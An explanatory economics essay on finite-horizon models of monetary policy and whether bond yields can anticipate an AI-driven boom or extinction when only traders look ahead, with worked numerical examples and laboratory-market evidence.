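### The forward-guidance puzzle

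Woodford's model also addresses a problem with the standard model, in which everyone looks ahead and forward guidance works implausibly well. Forward guidance is a central bank's promise to keep its short-term interest rate low in the future, which it can make even when the rate is about zero and there is little room to cut further. Central banks used such promises heavily in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis.

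Suppose a central bank announces that it will cut its interest rate by one point for a single quarter, n quarters from now, and leave the rate unchanged until then. If inflation stays fixed and φ = 1, the announcement raises today's spending by the same amount whether the cut is one quarter away or a hundred. In the full model, inflation also responds, because people spend more in every quarter before the cut and firms raise their prices. Higher expected inflation lowers the real interest rate, which encourages people to spend still more. A more distant cut gives this spiral more time to build, so the effect on today's spending grows without limit as n increases. Economists call this the forward-guidance puzzle, because it is hard to believe that promising a cut decades from now would raise spending more than promising one next year.

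In Woodford's model, short planning horizons remove the puzzle because a promise to hold interest rates down stops gaining strength once it extends beyond people's horizons. But if bond traders had the same short horizons, long-term yields would hardly react to a promise about distant rates, and in reality they do react. In *Make-up Strategies with Finite Planning Horizons but Forward-Looking Asset Prices*, Dupraz, Le Bihan and Matheron (2022) wanted a model that could account for the behavior of both households and markets. American households paid little attention when the Federal Reserve announced a new strategy in August 2020, but asset prices respond strongly and quickly to announcements about future interest rates. The journal version, *Make-up strategies with finite planning horizons but infinitely forward asset prices* (2024), makes the same argument in terms of households that discount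 the future and financial professionals who look further ahead.

### How yields carry the market's forecast to households

Dupraz and his co-authors keep Woodford's households and firms, with their short and varied horizons. They add a bond market that correctly anticipates the central bank's policy rate in every future period. The nominal yield on a bond that runs for n periods is then

iₜ,ₙ = (iₜ + E[iₜ₊₁] + … + E[iₜ₊ₙ₋₁]) ÷ n

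This is the relationship between long-term yields and expected short-term rates described earlier, without a term premium.

A household does not need to forecast interest rates itself when it takes out a long-term loan, because the loan's rate already reflects bond traders' forecasts. Suppose the central bank will hold its rate at 4% for five years and then at 2% for another five, and bond traders know this. The ten-year rate is then 3%. A family that borrows for ten years at 3% benefits from the later cut even if it has never heard of it, though it still decides for itself how much to borrow.

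Households in this model see the long-term yield, but they still have to predict inflation and output themselves, and they can do so only within their planning horizons. Suppose investors expect higher policy rates in ten years because they expect inflation to be higher by the same amount. The expected real rate in that year has not changed. But a household with a two-year horizon sees the higher long-term yield, assumes that inflation in year ten will be normal, and spends less because saving appears to earn a higher real return.

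For households with a horizon of h periods, the consumption equation is as follows, again leaving out demand shocks and taking all future values as expectations:

yₜ(h) = −σ × [(iₜ + … + iₜ₊ₕ) − (πₜ₊₁ + … + πₜ₊ₕ) + (b·iₜ₊ₕ₊₁ + b²·iₜ₊ₕ₊₂ + …)]

The first two groups of terms cover the planning horizon, within which the household considers both interest rates and inflation. The last group contains the interest rates beyond the horizon, which the household knows only through long-term yields. This group leaves out inflation because the household assumes that inflation beyond the horizon will be normal. Woodford's original model does not include the last group.

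The factor b, slightly below one, reduces the effect of rates beyond the horizon. If a household learns of a distant rate cut and expects its income to stay the same, it can spend more before the cut only by spending less afterward. When the cut is far away, the extra money has to last for many periods, so the household can add only a little to its spending in each. Within its planning horizon, the household also realizes that other people will spend more, which will raise its own income, so it can respond in full. It does not apply this reasoning past the horizon.

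If households can always borrow, b equals β, which the paper sets at 0.9988 a quarter, so distant interest rates lose very little of their effect. Borrowing limits make b smaller. Dupraz and colleagues assume that a household hits its limit with probability q in any given period, and that interest rates after that point don't affect its plans. Then b = β(1 − q). Their version with borrowing limits uses b = 0.96, which implies that a household has about a 15% chance of hitting its limit each year.

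If everyone looked ahead, such limits would not affect total spending in this model. They make households respond less to distant interest rates but more to changes in income, and the two effects would cancel exactly. With short horizons the effects no longer cancel, because households do not foresee the changes in income.

Averaging over all the horizons gives an equation for the whole economy:

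yₜ = φ·E[yₜ₊₁] − σ(iₜ − φ·E[πₜ₊₁]) − σ(1 − φ)·E[zₜ₊₁]

zₜ = b(iₜ + E[zₜ₊₁])

Everything before the last term is Woodford's demand equation. The variable z is a weighted sum of future policy rates, with a rate's weight multiplied by b for each period of delay. The market's foresight enters the equation only through z, and expected output and inflation are still multiplied by φ.

### A rate change twenty periods away

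The following calculation shows how much the last term matters. Hold inflation fixed and suppose that the policy rate will change for a single period, k periods from now. If everyone looked ahead, today's spending would respond in full. In Woodford's model the response is φ^k of that. With a forward-looking bond market it is

φ^k + (1 − φ)(b^k + φ·b^(k−1) + … + φ^(k−1)·b)

With φ = 0.8, b = 0.95 and k = 20, the 1.2% of households that look at least twenty periods ahead respond in full. The 20% that consider only the current period respond to the yield, by 0.95^20, or 36%, of the full effect. Those that look ten periods ahead have only ten periods of discounting beyond their horizon, so they respond by 60% of the full effect. The total response across all households is 45% of the full effect, compared with about 1% if the bond market were as short-sighted as the households.

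| Periods until the rate change | Short-sighted bond market | Forward-looking bond market, b = 0.95 | Forward-looking bond market, b = 0.9988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 89% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 11% | 73% | 99% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 45% | 98% |
| 40 | 0.01% | 16% | 96% |

How far households look ahead makes little difference when the bond market does the forecasting. Lowering φ from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the average horizon from four periods to one, but the response at twenty periods falls only from 45% to 38%. The factor b matters much more. At b = 0.9, the response would be 21%. Whether distant interest rates affect spending today therefore depends on how many households expect to run out of credit, as well as how many think about the future.

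### What the model implies for monetary policy

Dupraz and colleagues find the same contrast when inflation can also change. Their main version sets φ at 0.5, an average horizon of one quarter, in line with other economists' estimate from US data. Announcing a rate cut ten quarters in advance has practically no effect on output or inflation today if the bond market is short-sighted. With a forward-looking bond market, the effect barely declines even when the cut is fifty quarters away. The borrowing limits make it decline faster, but it remains substantial for cuts far in the future.

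The bond market's foresight also changes when output responds. If the central bank announces an interest rate cut seven quarters ahead and the bond market is short-sighted, output hardly moves at first and peaks when the cut arrives. With a forward-looking market, long-term yields fall immediately, so output rises on the day of the announcement and stays at about the same level until the cut.

Even so, the forward-guidance puzzle does not return. With the paper's parameter values, if everyone looked ahead, the spiral between spending and inflation would eventually multiply the effect of an announcement by about 1.16 for each additional quarter of delay. Short-sightedness reduces that factor to 1.16φ. The effect therefore shrinks toward zero as the delay grows if φ is below 0.86, which corresponds to an average horizon of less than about six quarters. This threshold is the same whether or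 not the bond market looks ahead. Market foresight strengthens the first response to an announcement, but the spiral depends on households and firms foreseeing each other's reactions, and bond yields do not help them do that.

The paper mainly evaluates "make-up" strategies, in which a central bank that has let inflation run too low promises to compensate with lower interest rates later. Under one such rule, the bank keeps a record of how far interest rates were above the level it would have chosen if it could have gone below zero, then holds rates down until it has made up the difference. Under another, average inflation targeting, the bank responds to inflation over several past years. Dupraz and his co-authors simulated the economy 500 times under each rule, for 300 quarters each time. The table shows how far inflation typically was from its target, in percentage points.

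| Central bank's rule | Nobody looks far ahead | Only the bond market looks far ahead | Everyone looks far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inflation targeting | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Making up for time spent at the lower bound | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| Targeting average inflation over four years | 1.19 | 1.20 | 0.50 |

The economists adjusted the size of the shocks in each column, so the useful comparisons are between rows within a column. Promises of low rates have almost no effect if nobody looks ahead and a suspiciously large effect if everybody does. If only the bond market looks ahead, making up for time spent at the lower bound reduces the typical miss by about 7%.

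The improvement from average inflation targeting is harder to interpret, because the simulated rule also reacts more strongly to inflation overall. When the economists removed that difference, the benefit in the middle column almost vanished. They also found that the lower bound can make average inflation targeting less useful relative to ordinary targeting. The rule works partly because the central bank promises lower rates in the near future, and it cannot deliver them if rates are already at the lower bound. If everyone looked ahead, the lower bound would make the rule more useful.

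### How much the bond market has to know

Dupraz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfectly rational financial markets "can seem extreme", but they do so mainly because it makes the model easy to solve. They mention evidence that even professional forecasters react too little to new information, and suggest that a natural extension would give markets more foresight than households, but not perfect foresight. Distant policy rates would then presumably have an effect between those of the two models.

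The assumption that bond markets look ahead is more demanding when the future is harder to predict. When a central bank announces that it will cut its rate on a particular date, traders only need to believe it, but if it promises to keep rates low until inflation recovers, they also have to forecast the economy. The central bank can help by publishing forecasts, though traders still need some view of how short-sighted households and firms will behave in the meantime. A distant boom or catastrophe is even harder to forecast, because no institution controls the event and can announce its date.

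Markets may not need many far-sighted traders to price assets well. Salle, Hommes and colleagues (2018) studied an asset market, in theory and in a laboratory experiment, in which traders plan only to a limited horizon. When all traders had short horizons, the price could stray far from the asset's fundamental value, the value justified by its future payments. A modest share of long-horizon forecasters was enough to bring the price back. This gives some support to the assumption that asset prices are forward-looking, although a laboratory market does not test whether anyone can forecast events thirty years away.

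Dupraz and his co-authors also leave out the trading that gets good forecasts into prices. Their bond traders have no wealth of their own, bear no risk and never run out of money to bet with. The yield equals the average of the policy rates that will follow. The model therefore assumes that bond prices contain correct forecasts of interest rates and shows what happens as a result.

The model contains neither explosive growth nor extinction. Output moves by a few percentage points around a steady level, and the equations are approximations that hold only near that level. The version with borrowing limits has a death rate, which is the mathematical origin of q, but a newborn household replaces each one that dies, so the population never shrinks. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite the model, they extend it to events that the original paper did not cover.

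## What markets can price when only they look ahead

In the 2023 extension by Chow and colleagues, interest rates reflect a boom or an extinction if bond traders foresee it, even when consumers are fully myopic. But people live through a boom and can notice it, unlike an extinction. Andrews and Farboodi report that the 2026 revision also lists myopic consumers among the reasons yields might not rise with expected growth.

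The test below combines short-sighted households like Woodford's with bond traders who forecast perfectly, and gives each group its own market. It does not come from any of these papers. Households borrow and lend for one year at a time, and traders set the prices of longer bonds by forecasting future one-year rates.

### A boom that only bond traders foresee

Suppose a share φ of households looks at least one year ahead and correctly predicts next year's output. The others assume that next year will be normal. Let y be output, in percent above the old normal, and let r be the change in the real one-year interest rate from its usual level. A household that expects to be 3% richer next year wants to spend 3% more now, and each extra percentage point of interest makes it spend σ percent less. Added together, households want to spend φ·yₜ₊₁ − σr. They can only spend what the economy produces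 this year, yₜ, so the interest rate has to settle at

r = (φ·yₜ₊₁ − yₜ)/σ

This is the demand equation of the finite-horizon model with inflation at its normal level, solved for the interest rate. If φ = 1, it is the growth term of the Ramsey rule.

With φ = 0.8 and σ = 1, if output is normal today and will be 3% higher next year, the one-year rate rises by 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 percentage points. It would rise by 3 points if everyone looked ahead.

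Bond traders can raise long-term yields before this increase happens. Suppose the one-year rate is usually 2% and the growth will begin in ten years, raising the rate to 4.4% in the tenth year. Traders who know this push the ten-year yield up by about 0.24 points today, nine years before any household changes its behavior, so the 2023 claim holds in this case.

If the boom continues at 3% a year, output after five years is 15% above the old normal and heading for 18%. The formula gives 0.8 × 18 − 15 = −0.6, so the one-year rate is 0.6 points below its starting level even though growth has not slowed. The 80% of households that foresee next year's growth still push the rate up by 2.4 points. But the other 20% believe the 15% gain is a windfall that will be gone next year, and their attempt to save it pushes the rate down by 3 points.

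These households want to save more as their accumulated gain grows. The short-term rate returns to its usual level after φ/(1 − φ) years of growth, which equals the average planning horizon of four years. With the one-quarter average horizon that Dupraz and colleagues use, the rise in the rate would last a single quarter.

If growth stops once output is 18% higher, the formula puts the rate 3.6 points below its usual level and keeps it there. At the start of the boom, traders who foresee this will accept a ten-year bond yield 0.9 points lower than before.

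### Learning what is normal

People do not keep treating the same income as a windfall for decades. Woodford's extension with learning allows for this, but Dupraz and his co-authors leave learning out. That omission matters little in a model of ordinary business cycles but a great deal in a model of a lasting boom.

If N is the level of output that households now regard as normal, the formula becomes

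r = (φ·yₜ₊₁ + (1 − φ)·N − yₜ)/σ

When output is 15% above the old normal and households have fully accepted that level, N is 15 and the rate is again 2.4 points above usual. If all households, including those that do not otherwise look ahead, also come to expect 3% growth every year, the rate is the full 3 points above usual.

Slower learning gives an intermediate result. The table shows a boom in which output grows by an extra 3% a year for six years and then stays at its new level. In the last column, households start from the old normal and each year move their idea of normal halfway towards what they last experienced. The figures are changes in percentage points, with φ = 0.8 for the short-sighted households.

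| Year | Output this year and next, above the old normal | Everyone looks ahead | Short-sighted households that never revise | Short-sighted households that learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 3% | +3.0 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| 3 | 6%, 9% | +3.0 | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| 6 | 15%, 18% | +3.0 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| 7 | 18%, 18% | 0 | −3.6 | −1.2 |
| 10 | 18%, 18% | 0 | −3.6 | −0.1 |
| Ten-year yield at the start of year 1 | | +1.8 | −0.9 | +0.7 |

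Bond traders in all three columns have the same information and forecast the same output, but yields differ because the traders expect households to respond differently to that output. If a boom continued indefinitely, the one-year rate would stay above its usual level only if households with φ = 0.8 closed more than a quarter of the gap each year.

Chow and colleagues mention a harder case, "fully myopic" consumers. If no household looks even one year ahead, φ is zero, so the one-year rate doesn't rise when growth begins, and it falls as soon as people have a windfall to save. If households accept each new income as normal as soon as they receive it, the rate stays where it was. It rises only if recent growth leads them to expect more. This modest foresight requires no knowledge of what caused the boom, but without it even perfect traders have no higher short-term rates to forecast.

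### How far the formula can go

The formula is an approximation for small changes. An 18% gain is already large for it, and at 30% growth a year it breaks down. Measuring output in percent or in logarithms makes little difference when changes are small. But after five years of 30% growth, the version without learning puts the one-year rate 35 percentage points above its usual level if we use percent, and 5 points below if we use logarithms. The formula also ignores the debts that build up as households with different expectations lend to one another.

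The formula's reasoning is more useful here than its numbers. After five years of 30% growth, people have 3.7 times their old income. A household that still expected to return to its old income next year would be ignoring something much more obvious than a 3% raise. Households therefore probably learn faster in an explosive boom than in a mild one, which favors the 2023 claim in the case most central to it. But traders still need to predict that learning years in advance, for a kind of growth nobody has seen.

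Firms could also push up the short-term rate. The calculation holds output fixed and leaves out investment, but a boom creates projects worth borrowing for, and firms may compete for savings whether or not households expect to be richer. *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI*, a forum reply to Chow and his co-authors, suggests this as an alternative explanation for the historical link between interest rates and growth. Although it competes with their theory of that link, it helps their case if households are myopic, because bond traders could forecast the firms' borrowing and price it in even if households foresaw nothing.

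A central bank complicates the forecast, but traders still ultimately have to predict saving and growth. The bank can hold its policy rate away from the level in the formula for a while, but then households want to buy more or less than the economy produces. Chow and colleagues point out that prices and wages have time to adjust over ten or thirty years, so the real rate over those horizons should depend more on saving and growth than on the bank's choices.

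### When households can buy the long bonds too

So far we have assumed that households don't trade long bonds. Suppose instead that they can buy them as easily as anyone else, and that traders have raised the ten-year yield from 2% to 3% because they expect a boom near the end of the decade. A household that expects an ordinary income in ten years sees a better return than usual and no reason to spend more today, so it cuts its spending to buy the bonds.

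The economy still produces the same amount this year, and somebody has to consume it, so the one-year rate has to fall until households stop trying to save more. In the extreme case, every household considers only the current year and can buy as many long bonds as it wants. They will lend for ten years at the usual 2%, so the ten-year yield cannot rise above that. Even if traders forecast every one-year rate correctly, the ten-year yield will show no sign of the boom, because low one-year rates before the boom offset the high ones during it.

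In the model of Dupraz and colleagues, by contrast, a higher long-term yield reduces spending. In their model the central bank sets the short-term rate and output adjusts, whereas here output is fixed and the short-term rate adjusts. Their assumption is better over a quarter or two, but fixed output is the better assumption over a decade.

The two statements about myopic consumers are therefore compatible. If households keep to short-term saving and learn from the growth once it arrives, yields can reflect a boom that only traders foresee. Yields can stay flat if households willingly buy long bonds, and can fall if households mistake the boom for a windfall.

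### An extinction that only bond traders foresee

Suppose there is a 1% chance of extinction each year, and bond traders know this but households don't. Households go on saving as before, so the one-year rate stays at 2% for as long as anyone is alive.

A trader with $100 to invest for ten years can buy a ten-year bond or keep reinvesting in one-year bonds. At 2% a year, either will give her $121.90 if humanity survives, which has a probability of about 90%, and nothing of any use if it doesn't. The danger makes both investments less attractive by the same amount, so it gives her no reason to sell one and buy the other.

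Well-informed traders who foresee a risk of extinction over the next decade would not raise the ten-year yield, and their trading would reverse a rise that had another cause. If the yield rose to 3%, a trader could borrow $100 for a year at 2%, renew the loan at that rate every year, and put the money into the ten-year bond. If humanity survived, she would collect $134.39, repay $121.90 and keep about $12.50. If it did not, no one would be left to collect the debt. She would therefore make this trade even if she thought extinction was very likely, and traders like her would push the yield back down to 2%.

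Andrews and Farboodi's point about assets that pay on the same date also applies to a ten-year bond and ten years of reinvestment. Trading can keep their prices in line with each other, but it cannot determine how much of today's consumption either is worth unless somebody is choosing between spending and saving.

The survival probability also acts through that choice in the Euler equation. Chow and colleagues' forum post gives the example of a person who expects a 50% chance of extinction next year and otherwise the same income as now. If she borrows $10 at zero interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average. She would want to keep borrowing until the interest rate reached 100%, when she would have to repay $20 on a $10 loan. A hazard of 1% a year creates the same motive to borrow, but a much weaker one. An investor who borrows $100 for ten years at 2% owes $121.90, but expects to repay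 about $110 on average because she may not survive to repay the loan.

If an investor who recognizes a hazard borrows money and spends it on consumption, she uses up savings that others would have borrowed, and interest rates rise on both short and long loans. If she only moves her money from long bonds to short ones, she does not have this effect. A hazard that households ignore can therefore affect yields only through the saving and spending of the investors who recognize it, and how much they can move rates depends on their share of the economy's spending.

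### Betting that others will notice

Chow and his co-authors propose two separate responses: borrowing to spend, and betting that real rates will rise, for instance by selling long-term government bonds short. They estimate that a fund holding long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points. Investors who had bet against the fund would make a large profit, as long as rates rose while money was still useful to them.

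They acknowledge that the bet fails if unaligned AI kills everyone overnight, before the market corrects. In their view, refusing the bet for this reason requires believing both that AI will take off extremely fast and that the forces pushing markets toward efficiency are weak. The second belief is unnecessary when households set the short-term rate. In the example above, the traders are perfectly informed and have taken every profitable trade between bonds, yet the yield never rises.

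The forum reply mentioned earlier develops this objection with the example of a machine that will pay out $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. Whoever owns the machine on that day will have no use for the money, so nobody should pay for it the day before or, by the same reasoning, the day before that. A buyer could gain only by reselling it to someone who understood less. Similarly, an investor who bets on higher interest rates needs other people to recognize the danger and save less in response while there is still time to enjoy the winnings. But people who fear losing their jobs to AI might save more.

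The objection is right about sudden extinction but too broad in treating a boom the same way. Wealth is still useful after growth accelerates. Under logarithmic utility, a year of 30% growth reduces the value of an extra dollar by only 23%, so a trader who has correctly bet on higher rates has time to profit. The objection would apply to a boom only if abundance arrived so suddenly and completely that nobody cared about money by the time rates moved. The reply assumes extinction or shared explosive growth for the sake of argument, and its author later added that many investors with short timelines expect futures in which savings still have some value.

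In a middle case, households are short-sighted but recognize a danger once it is close. Suppose 80% of them look at least a year ahead and notice a 3% chance of extinction in the coming year. Those households want 3 percentage points more interest to lend and the rest want nothing extra, so the one-year rate rises by about 2.4 points. This matches the rise in the first year of the boom, but it doesn't fade, because surviving another year under threat gives households no windfall to save.

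If traders expect the 3% hazard to last through the second half of a ten-year bond's life, they could push its yield up by about 1.2 points today, compared with 1.5 if everyone looked ahead. An extra 3% of growth over the same five years would raise the yield by only 0.6 points if households never revised their idea of normal. A danger that becomes visible a year ahead can therefore raise yields more than a boom.

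Whether asset prices can forecast growth or catastrophe depends on what households can observe. Households can learn about growth from their own incomes, but a record of past years contains no extinctions, however dangerous those years were. If they judge the hazard by experience alone, each year they survive will reassure them. They would need another warning, such as a serious accident or an announcement they believed, and traders would have to predict how households would react to it.

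### A disaster that leaves survivors

Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, used the sharp contractions of the two world wars and the Great Depression to estimate how likely economic disasters are, and argued that they help explain why safe interest rates are so low. Households that do not foresee a survivable disaster will not build up precautionary savings against it, so the one-year rate stays at its usual level until the disaster happens.

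Bond traders can still price some of the danger, because people will still want to be repaid after a disaster of this kind. If the one-year rate falls after the disaster, a ten-year bond protects traders better than reinvesting in one-year bonds every year, so they accept a lower yield on it.

Suppose traders see a 10% chance of a disaster in five years that would halve their consumption and lower one-year rates by two points for the following five years. If the disaster happened, reinvesting in one-year bonds would earn about one point a year less over the decade. Under logarithmic utility, a dollar would be worth twice as much to traders after the disaster, so they give that future a weight of 0.2, against 0.9 for the future without a disaster. The disaster therefore gets 18% of the total weight, and the ten-year yield falls by that share of one point, or about 0.18 points. If households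 had seen the same danger and saved for it, the yield would have fallen by nearly a full point.

The one-year rate could also rise after the disaster. If output drops by 10% and stays there, but the households that do not look ahead assume it will be back to normal next year, they will try to borrow in the meantime. With φ = 0.8, the formula gives a rate 2 points above its usual level. A ten-year bond is then poor protection, and traders who foresee the disaster demand a higher yield. So the risk of disaster can move yields in either direction, depending on whether households regard their losses as temporary.

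### If only households look ahead

In the reverse case, households foresee the event, but bond traders assume that the one-year rate will always return to its usual level. Households that know a boom is ten years away want to borrow for ten years at today's yield and repay the loans from their higher incomes. If they can only borrow for a year at a time, the one-year rate does not change until growth is a year away, and the ten-year yield gives no early warning. An existing extinction hazard raises the one-year rate immediately, because savers want compensation for this year's danger. The ten-year yield follows only if traders realize that the hazard will last.

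The table compares the possibilities. It assumes that short-sighted households do not recognize an event before it happens and that households trade only one-year bonds.

| Who looks ahead | Boom | Extinction | Disaster with survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households and traders | Long-term yields rise before growth begins | Yields rise with the hazard | Yields fall because people save more |
| Only traders | Long-term yields rise early if the boom will raise one-year rates, and otherwise stay flat or fall | Trading has no effect; yields rise only if far-sighted investors spend more or save less | Yields move a little, in the direction traders expect one-year rates to take afterward |
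| Only households | One-year rates rise when growth is a year away, and long-term yields give no early warning | One-year rates rise once there is a hazard; long-term yields follow if traders expect it to last | One-year rates fall once the danger is near; long-term yields follow if traders expect it to last |
| Nobody | Yields can respond only after growth has begun | Yields do not change | Yields can respond only after the disaster |

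## Who looks ahead, and can they move the price?

Much of what economists know about how far people look ahead comes from studying monetary policy. A central bank announces its plans for the coming years on a known date, so researchers can find out who noticed and whose expectations changed.

### How far households look

On August 27, 2020, Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, announced a new strategy. After a period of inflation below 2%, the Fed would aim for inflation moderately above 2% for some time. For *Average Inflation Targeting and Household Expectations* (2021), Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues added questions about the Fed to a daily survey of American households, starting the day before the speech. That first day, 24% of respondents said they had heard news about the Fed or monetary policy. The share peaked at 33% the day after the speech and then fell, although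 the press had covered the speech extensively. Fewer than half of those who had heard any news said it was about a new strategy.

People who had heard news after Powell's speech were no more likely to identify the Fed's new strategy than people who answered before he announced it. When Coibion and colleagues repeated the survey a year later, the share who identified it had risen only from 23% to 30%, and more people still thought the Fed was following the old strategy.

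Inattention was only part of the problem. The researchers explained the new strategy to some randomly chosen respondents and ordinary inflation targeting to others. Both groups lowered their forecasts of inflation, economic growth and their own income, with no meaningful difference between them, although the new strategy was meant to keep expected inflation up. Households can therefore receive accurate news about the future without understanding its implications. This may vary between countries and questions. Dupraz and colleagues mention a study in which German households raised their inflation expectations when asked to imagine the European Central Bank making a similar change.

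López-Salido, Gust and Herbst (2021), in *Short-term Planning, Monetary Policy, and Macroeconomic Persistence*, estimated the mix of planning horizons among households and firms by fitting Woodford's finite-horizon model to US data on output growth, inflation and interest rates from 1966 to 2007. In their average estimate, about 50% consider only the current quarter, about 25% look one quarter further, and very few look beyond two years. This corresponds to a foresight parameter φ of 0.5.

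Taken literally, that value means that about 0.4% of households look at least two years ahead and practically none look ahead twenty. But these small shares come from the formula Woodford assumed for the spread of horizons, which the data hardly test. López-Salido and colleagues found that a version in which everyone looks exactly one quarter ahead fits slightly better. Many people also plan for their own distant future by paying into pensions and taking out thirty-year mortgages, but they seem to leave changes in the wider economy out of those plans.

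Both studies used data from before the recent progress in AI. A family that ignores the central bank might well notice a technology that threatens its jobs. It would save more if it expected to lose income and less if it expected to get rich, so attention alone does not determine whether interest rates would rise or fall.

### How far bond traders look

Dupraz and colleagues assume that markets are more far-sighted than households, relying on work such as a 2021 study by Eric Swanson, which found that asset prices respond strongly and quickly to announcements about future policy. Bond traders also seem to follow AI, since Andrews and Farboodi find that Treasury yields moved around the release dates of major AI models. We would expect traders to pay more attention than households because traders lose money when they miss something.

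Traders can respond quickly and still be wrong. Powell's new strategy implied that short-term rates would stay low for longer, which should have lowered long-term yields. According to Coibion and colleagues, several measures of real and nominal market rates rose instead. Traders may have doubted the promise or reacted to something else, but the episode is poor evidence that they understood the strategy's long-run consequences.

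Traders also don't need a long horizon to respond quickly. Someone who intends to sell a thirty-year bond tomorrow has to predict what other traders will pay tomorrow. If every trader thinks this way, the price can react to each announcement within minutes and still be far from the value the bond's payments justify. It is hard to tell from market data whether this has happened because nobody knows the correct price, whereas in a laboratory the experimenter does.

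### Laboratory markets with short and long horizons

The early results from Salle, Hommes and their co-authors, mentioned earlier with the bond traders of Dupraz and colleagues, came from an experiment at the University of Amsterdam in 2016. *Are Long-Horizon Expectations (De-)Stabilizing?*, by Evans, Hommes and colleagues, is the final version of that work and covers 240 participants in groups of ten. Participants traded chickens, each of which laid a fixed number of eggs per period, and could consume the eggs or exchange them for more chickens.

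The participants' only task was to forecast the price of a chicken. A computer then worked out how many chickens a person with that forecast should buy or sell, and set the price at which supply equaled demand. In every period there was a 5% chance that avian flu would kill all the chickens and end the market, so a chicken was worth 19 times the number of eggs it laid per period. Participants knew the number of eggs and the risk of flu, but the experimenters did not tell them what a chicken was worth. Participants were equally likely to be paid for accurate forecasts or for the eggs they consumed.

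Some participants forecast only the next period's price, while others forecast the average price over the next ten periods. The experimenters varied the share of long-horizon forecasters from none to all, with six groups for each share, and ran 63 markets in total. Horizons matter because a person who looks one period ahead cares mostly about the resale price, while a person who looks ten periods ahead also counts on many more eggs. The middle column of the table shows how far the price would rise above its fundamental value if every forecast were 10% too high, calculated with the formula in Evans and colleagues.

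| Share of participants forecasting ten periods ahead | Error in the price if all forecasts are 10% too high | Markets in which the price moved closer to fundamental value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | Fewer than half |
| 30% | 8.6% | Fewer than two thirds |
| 50% | 8.2% | Most |
| 100% | 7.5% | All but one |

When everyone had a short horizon, some markets produced bubbles in which chickens sold for several times their fundamental value before the price crashed. Raising the share of long-horizon forecasters from none to 30%, and again from 30% to 50%, significantly reduced the mispricing. Going from 50% to 100% made no significant difference. Evans and colleagues conclude that "even a modest share" of long-horizon forecasters is enough, but it took 50% to work reliably. At 30%, prices often still failed to settle at the right level.

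The long-horizon forecasters succeeded partly because they disagreed, which kept them from all settling on the same wrong price, and not because they were unusually accurate. In the evenly mixed markets, their forecasts were nearly three times as spread out as those of the short-horizon participants. More than half of the short-horizon participants made forecasts consistent with extending the latest trend, which is close to self-fulfilling when others do the same. They did not stop doing this with practice, and some groups produced larger bubbles in later markets than in earlier ones.

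This result probably carries over to bonds only in part. The experiment supports the fairly general point that prices stay closer to an asset's payments when enough traders plan to hold it for a while, even if the traders disagree. But the participants faced the same number of eggs and the same risk in every period, so a long horizon meant averaging over a future much like the present. Nobody had to foresee an event without precedent. The flu was a kind of extinction hazard, but everyone knew its exact probability, whereas most people may not recognize the hazard from AI at all.

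The participants were not typical households either, since two thirds had a background in economics or finance, according to an earlier version of the paper (Evans, Hommes and colleagues, 2019). The computer made their trades, and they could neither borrow nor sell short. Group members all started with the same number of chickens, so each began with an equal share of the market, whereas in a real bond market a few investors can hold most of the money.

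### How much a foresighted minority can do

The marginal investor sets an asset's price through their willingness to buy or sell a little more. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues suggest thinking of asset prices roughly as a wealth-weighted average across investors. In a simple version of this idea, each investor bets in proportion to both the money they are willing to risk and the gap between the market yield and the yield they consider right. If investors with 10% of that money expect a boom that justifies a yield of 5%, and the rest consider 2% right, buying and selling balance at a market yield of 2.3%.

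The minority who look ahead move the yield only a tenth of the way. If they turn out to be right, their influence grows because they win money from everyone else.

Extinction is different because, as we saw, trading between short and long bonds cannot by itself price it. Pricing it depends on how much people who foresee the danger spend. The following calculation does not come from any of the works discussed so far. It uses the Euler equation with logarithmic utility and assumes that all households can borrow and are equally impatient.

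A household that foresees an extinction hazard λ wants its consumption to grow by r − ρ − λ a year for as long as humanity survives. A household that does not foresee it wants growth of r − ρ. Let ω be the share of total consumption that belongs to people who foresee the hazard. Total consumption then grows by r − ρ − ωλ, and this has to equal the economy's growth rate g. Solving for the interest rate gives

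r = ρ + g + ωλ

If everyone foresees the hazard, ω is 1 and the result is the Ramsey rule with extinction risk. If ω is 10% and the hazard λ is 2% a year, the rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. That rise would be indistinguishable from ordinary movements in the term premium, even though the hazard implies a 33% chance of extinction within twenty years.

The effect also shrinks over time. People who foresee the hazard spend more now and have less later, so each year that humanity survives, their consumption falls by about 2% relative to everyone else's. After twenty years, they consume a third less than if they had ignored the danger like everyone else, and their share of total consumption has dropped from 10% to about 7%. If bond traders foresee this decline, a twenty-year yield reflects the average effect over the period, about 0.17 points.

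| Share of consumption by people who foresee a 2% hazard | Rise in the one-year rate today (percentage points) | Their share after twenty years | Rise in the twenty-year yield today (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 7% | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 22% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 40% | 0.90 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 100% | 2.00 |

The minority who foresee the hazard start with a larger share of consumption than of wealth, which increases their effect on the interest rate. Under logarithmic utility, a household spends a fraction ρ + λ of its wealth, including future earnings, each year. With ρ at 1%, people who foresee the hazard spend 3% a year and the others spend 1%. A group with 10% of all wealth would therefore start with 25% of all consumption and raise the rate by half a percentage point. To spend this much, however, its members must be able to borrow against their future earnings,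 and many people cannot.

*Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate* (Caplin and Leahy, 2023) explains how borrowing limits affect market rates. If people want to borrow but can't, they don't influence the rate at the margin, so it mainly reflects the preferences of wealthy savers. In the case of extinction, the people excluded are those who would push the rate up.

So it matters whether wealthy savers look further ahead than others. Caplin and Leahy cite evidence that people who tend to plan accumulate more wealth, and that the wealthy show more self-control. Some economists have argued that people with accurate beliefs end up rich because they invest better. Others have shown that irrational traders can earn higher returns by taking more risk. Caplin and Leahy find few clear lessons about market interest rates in this research.

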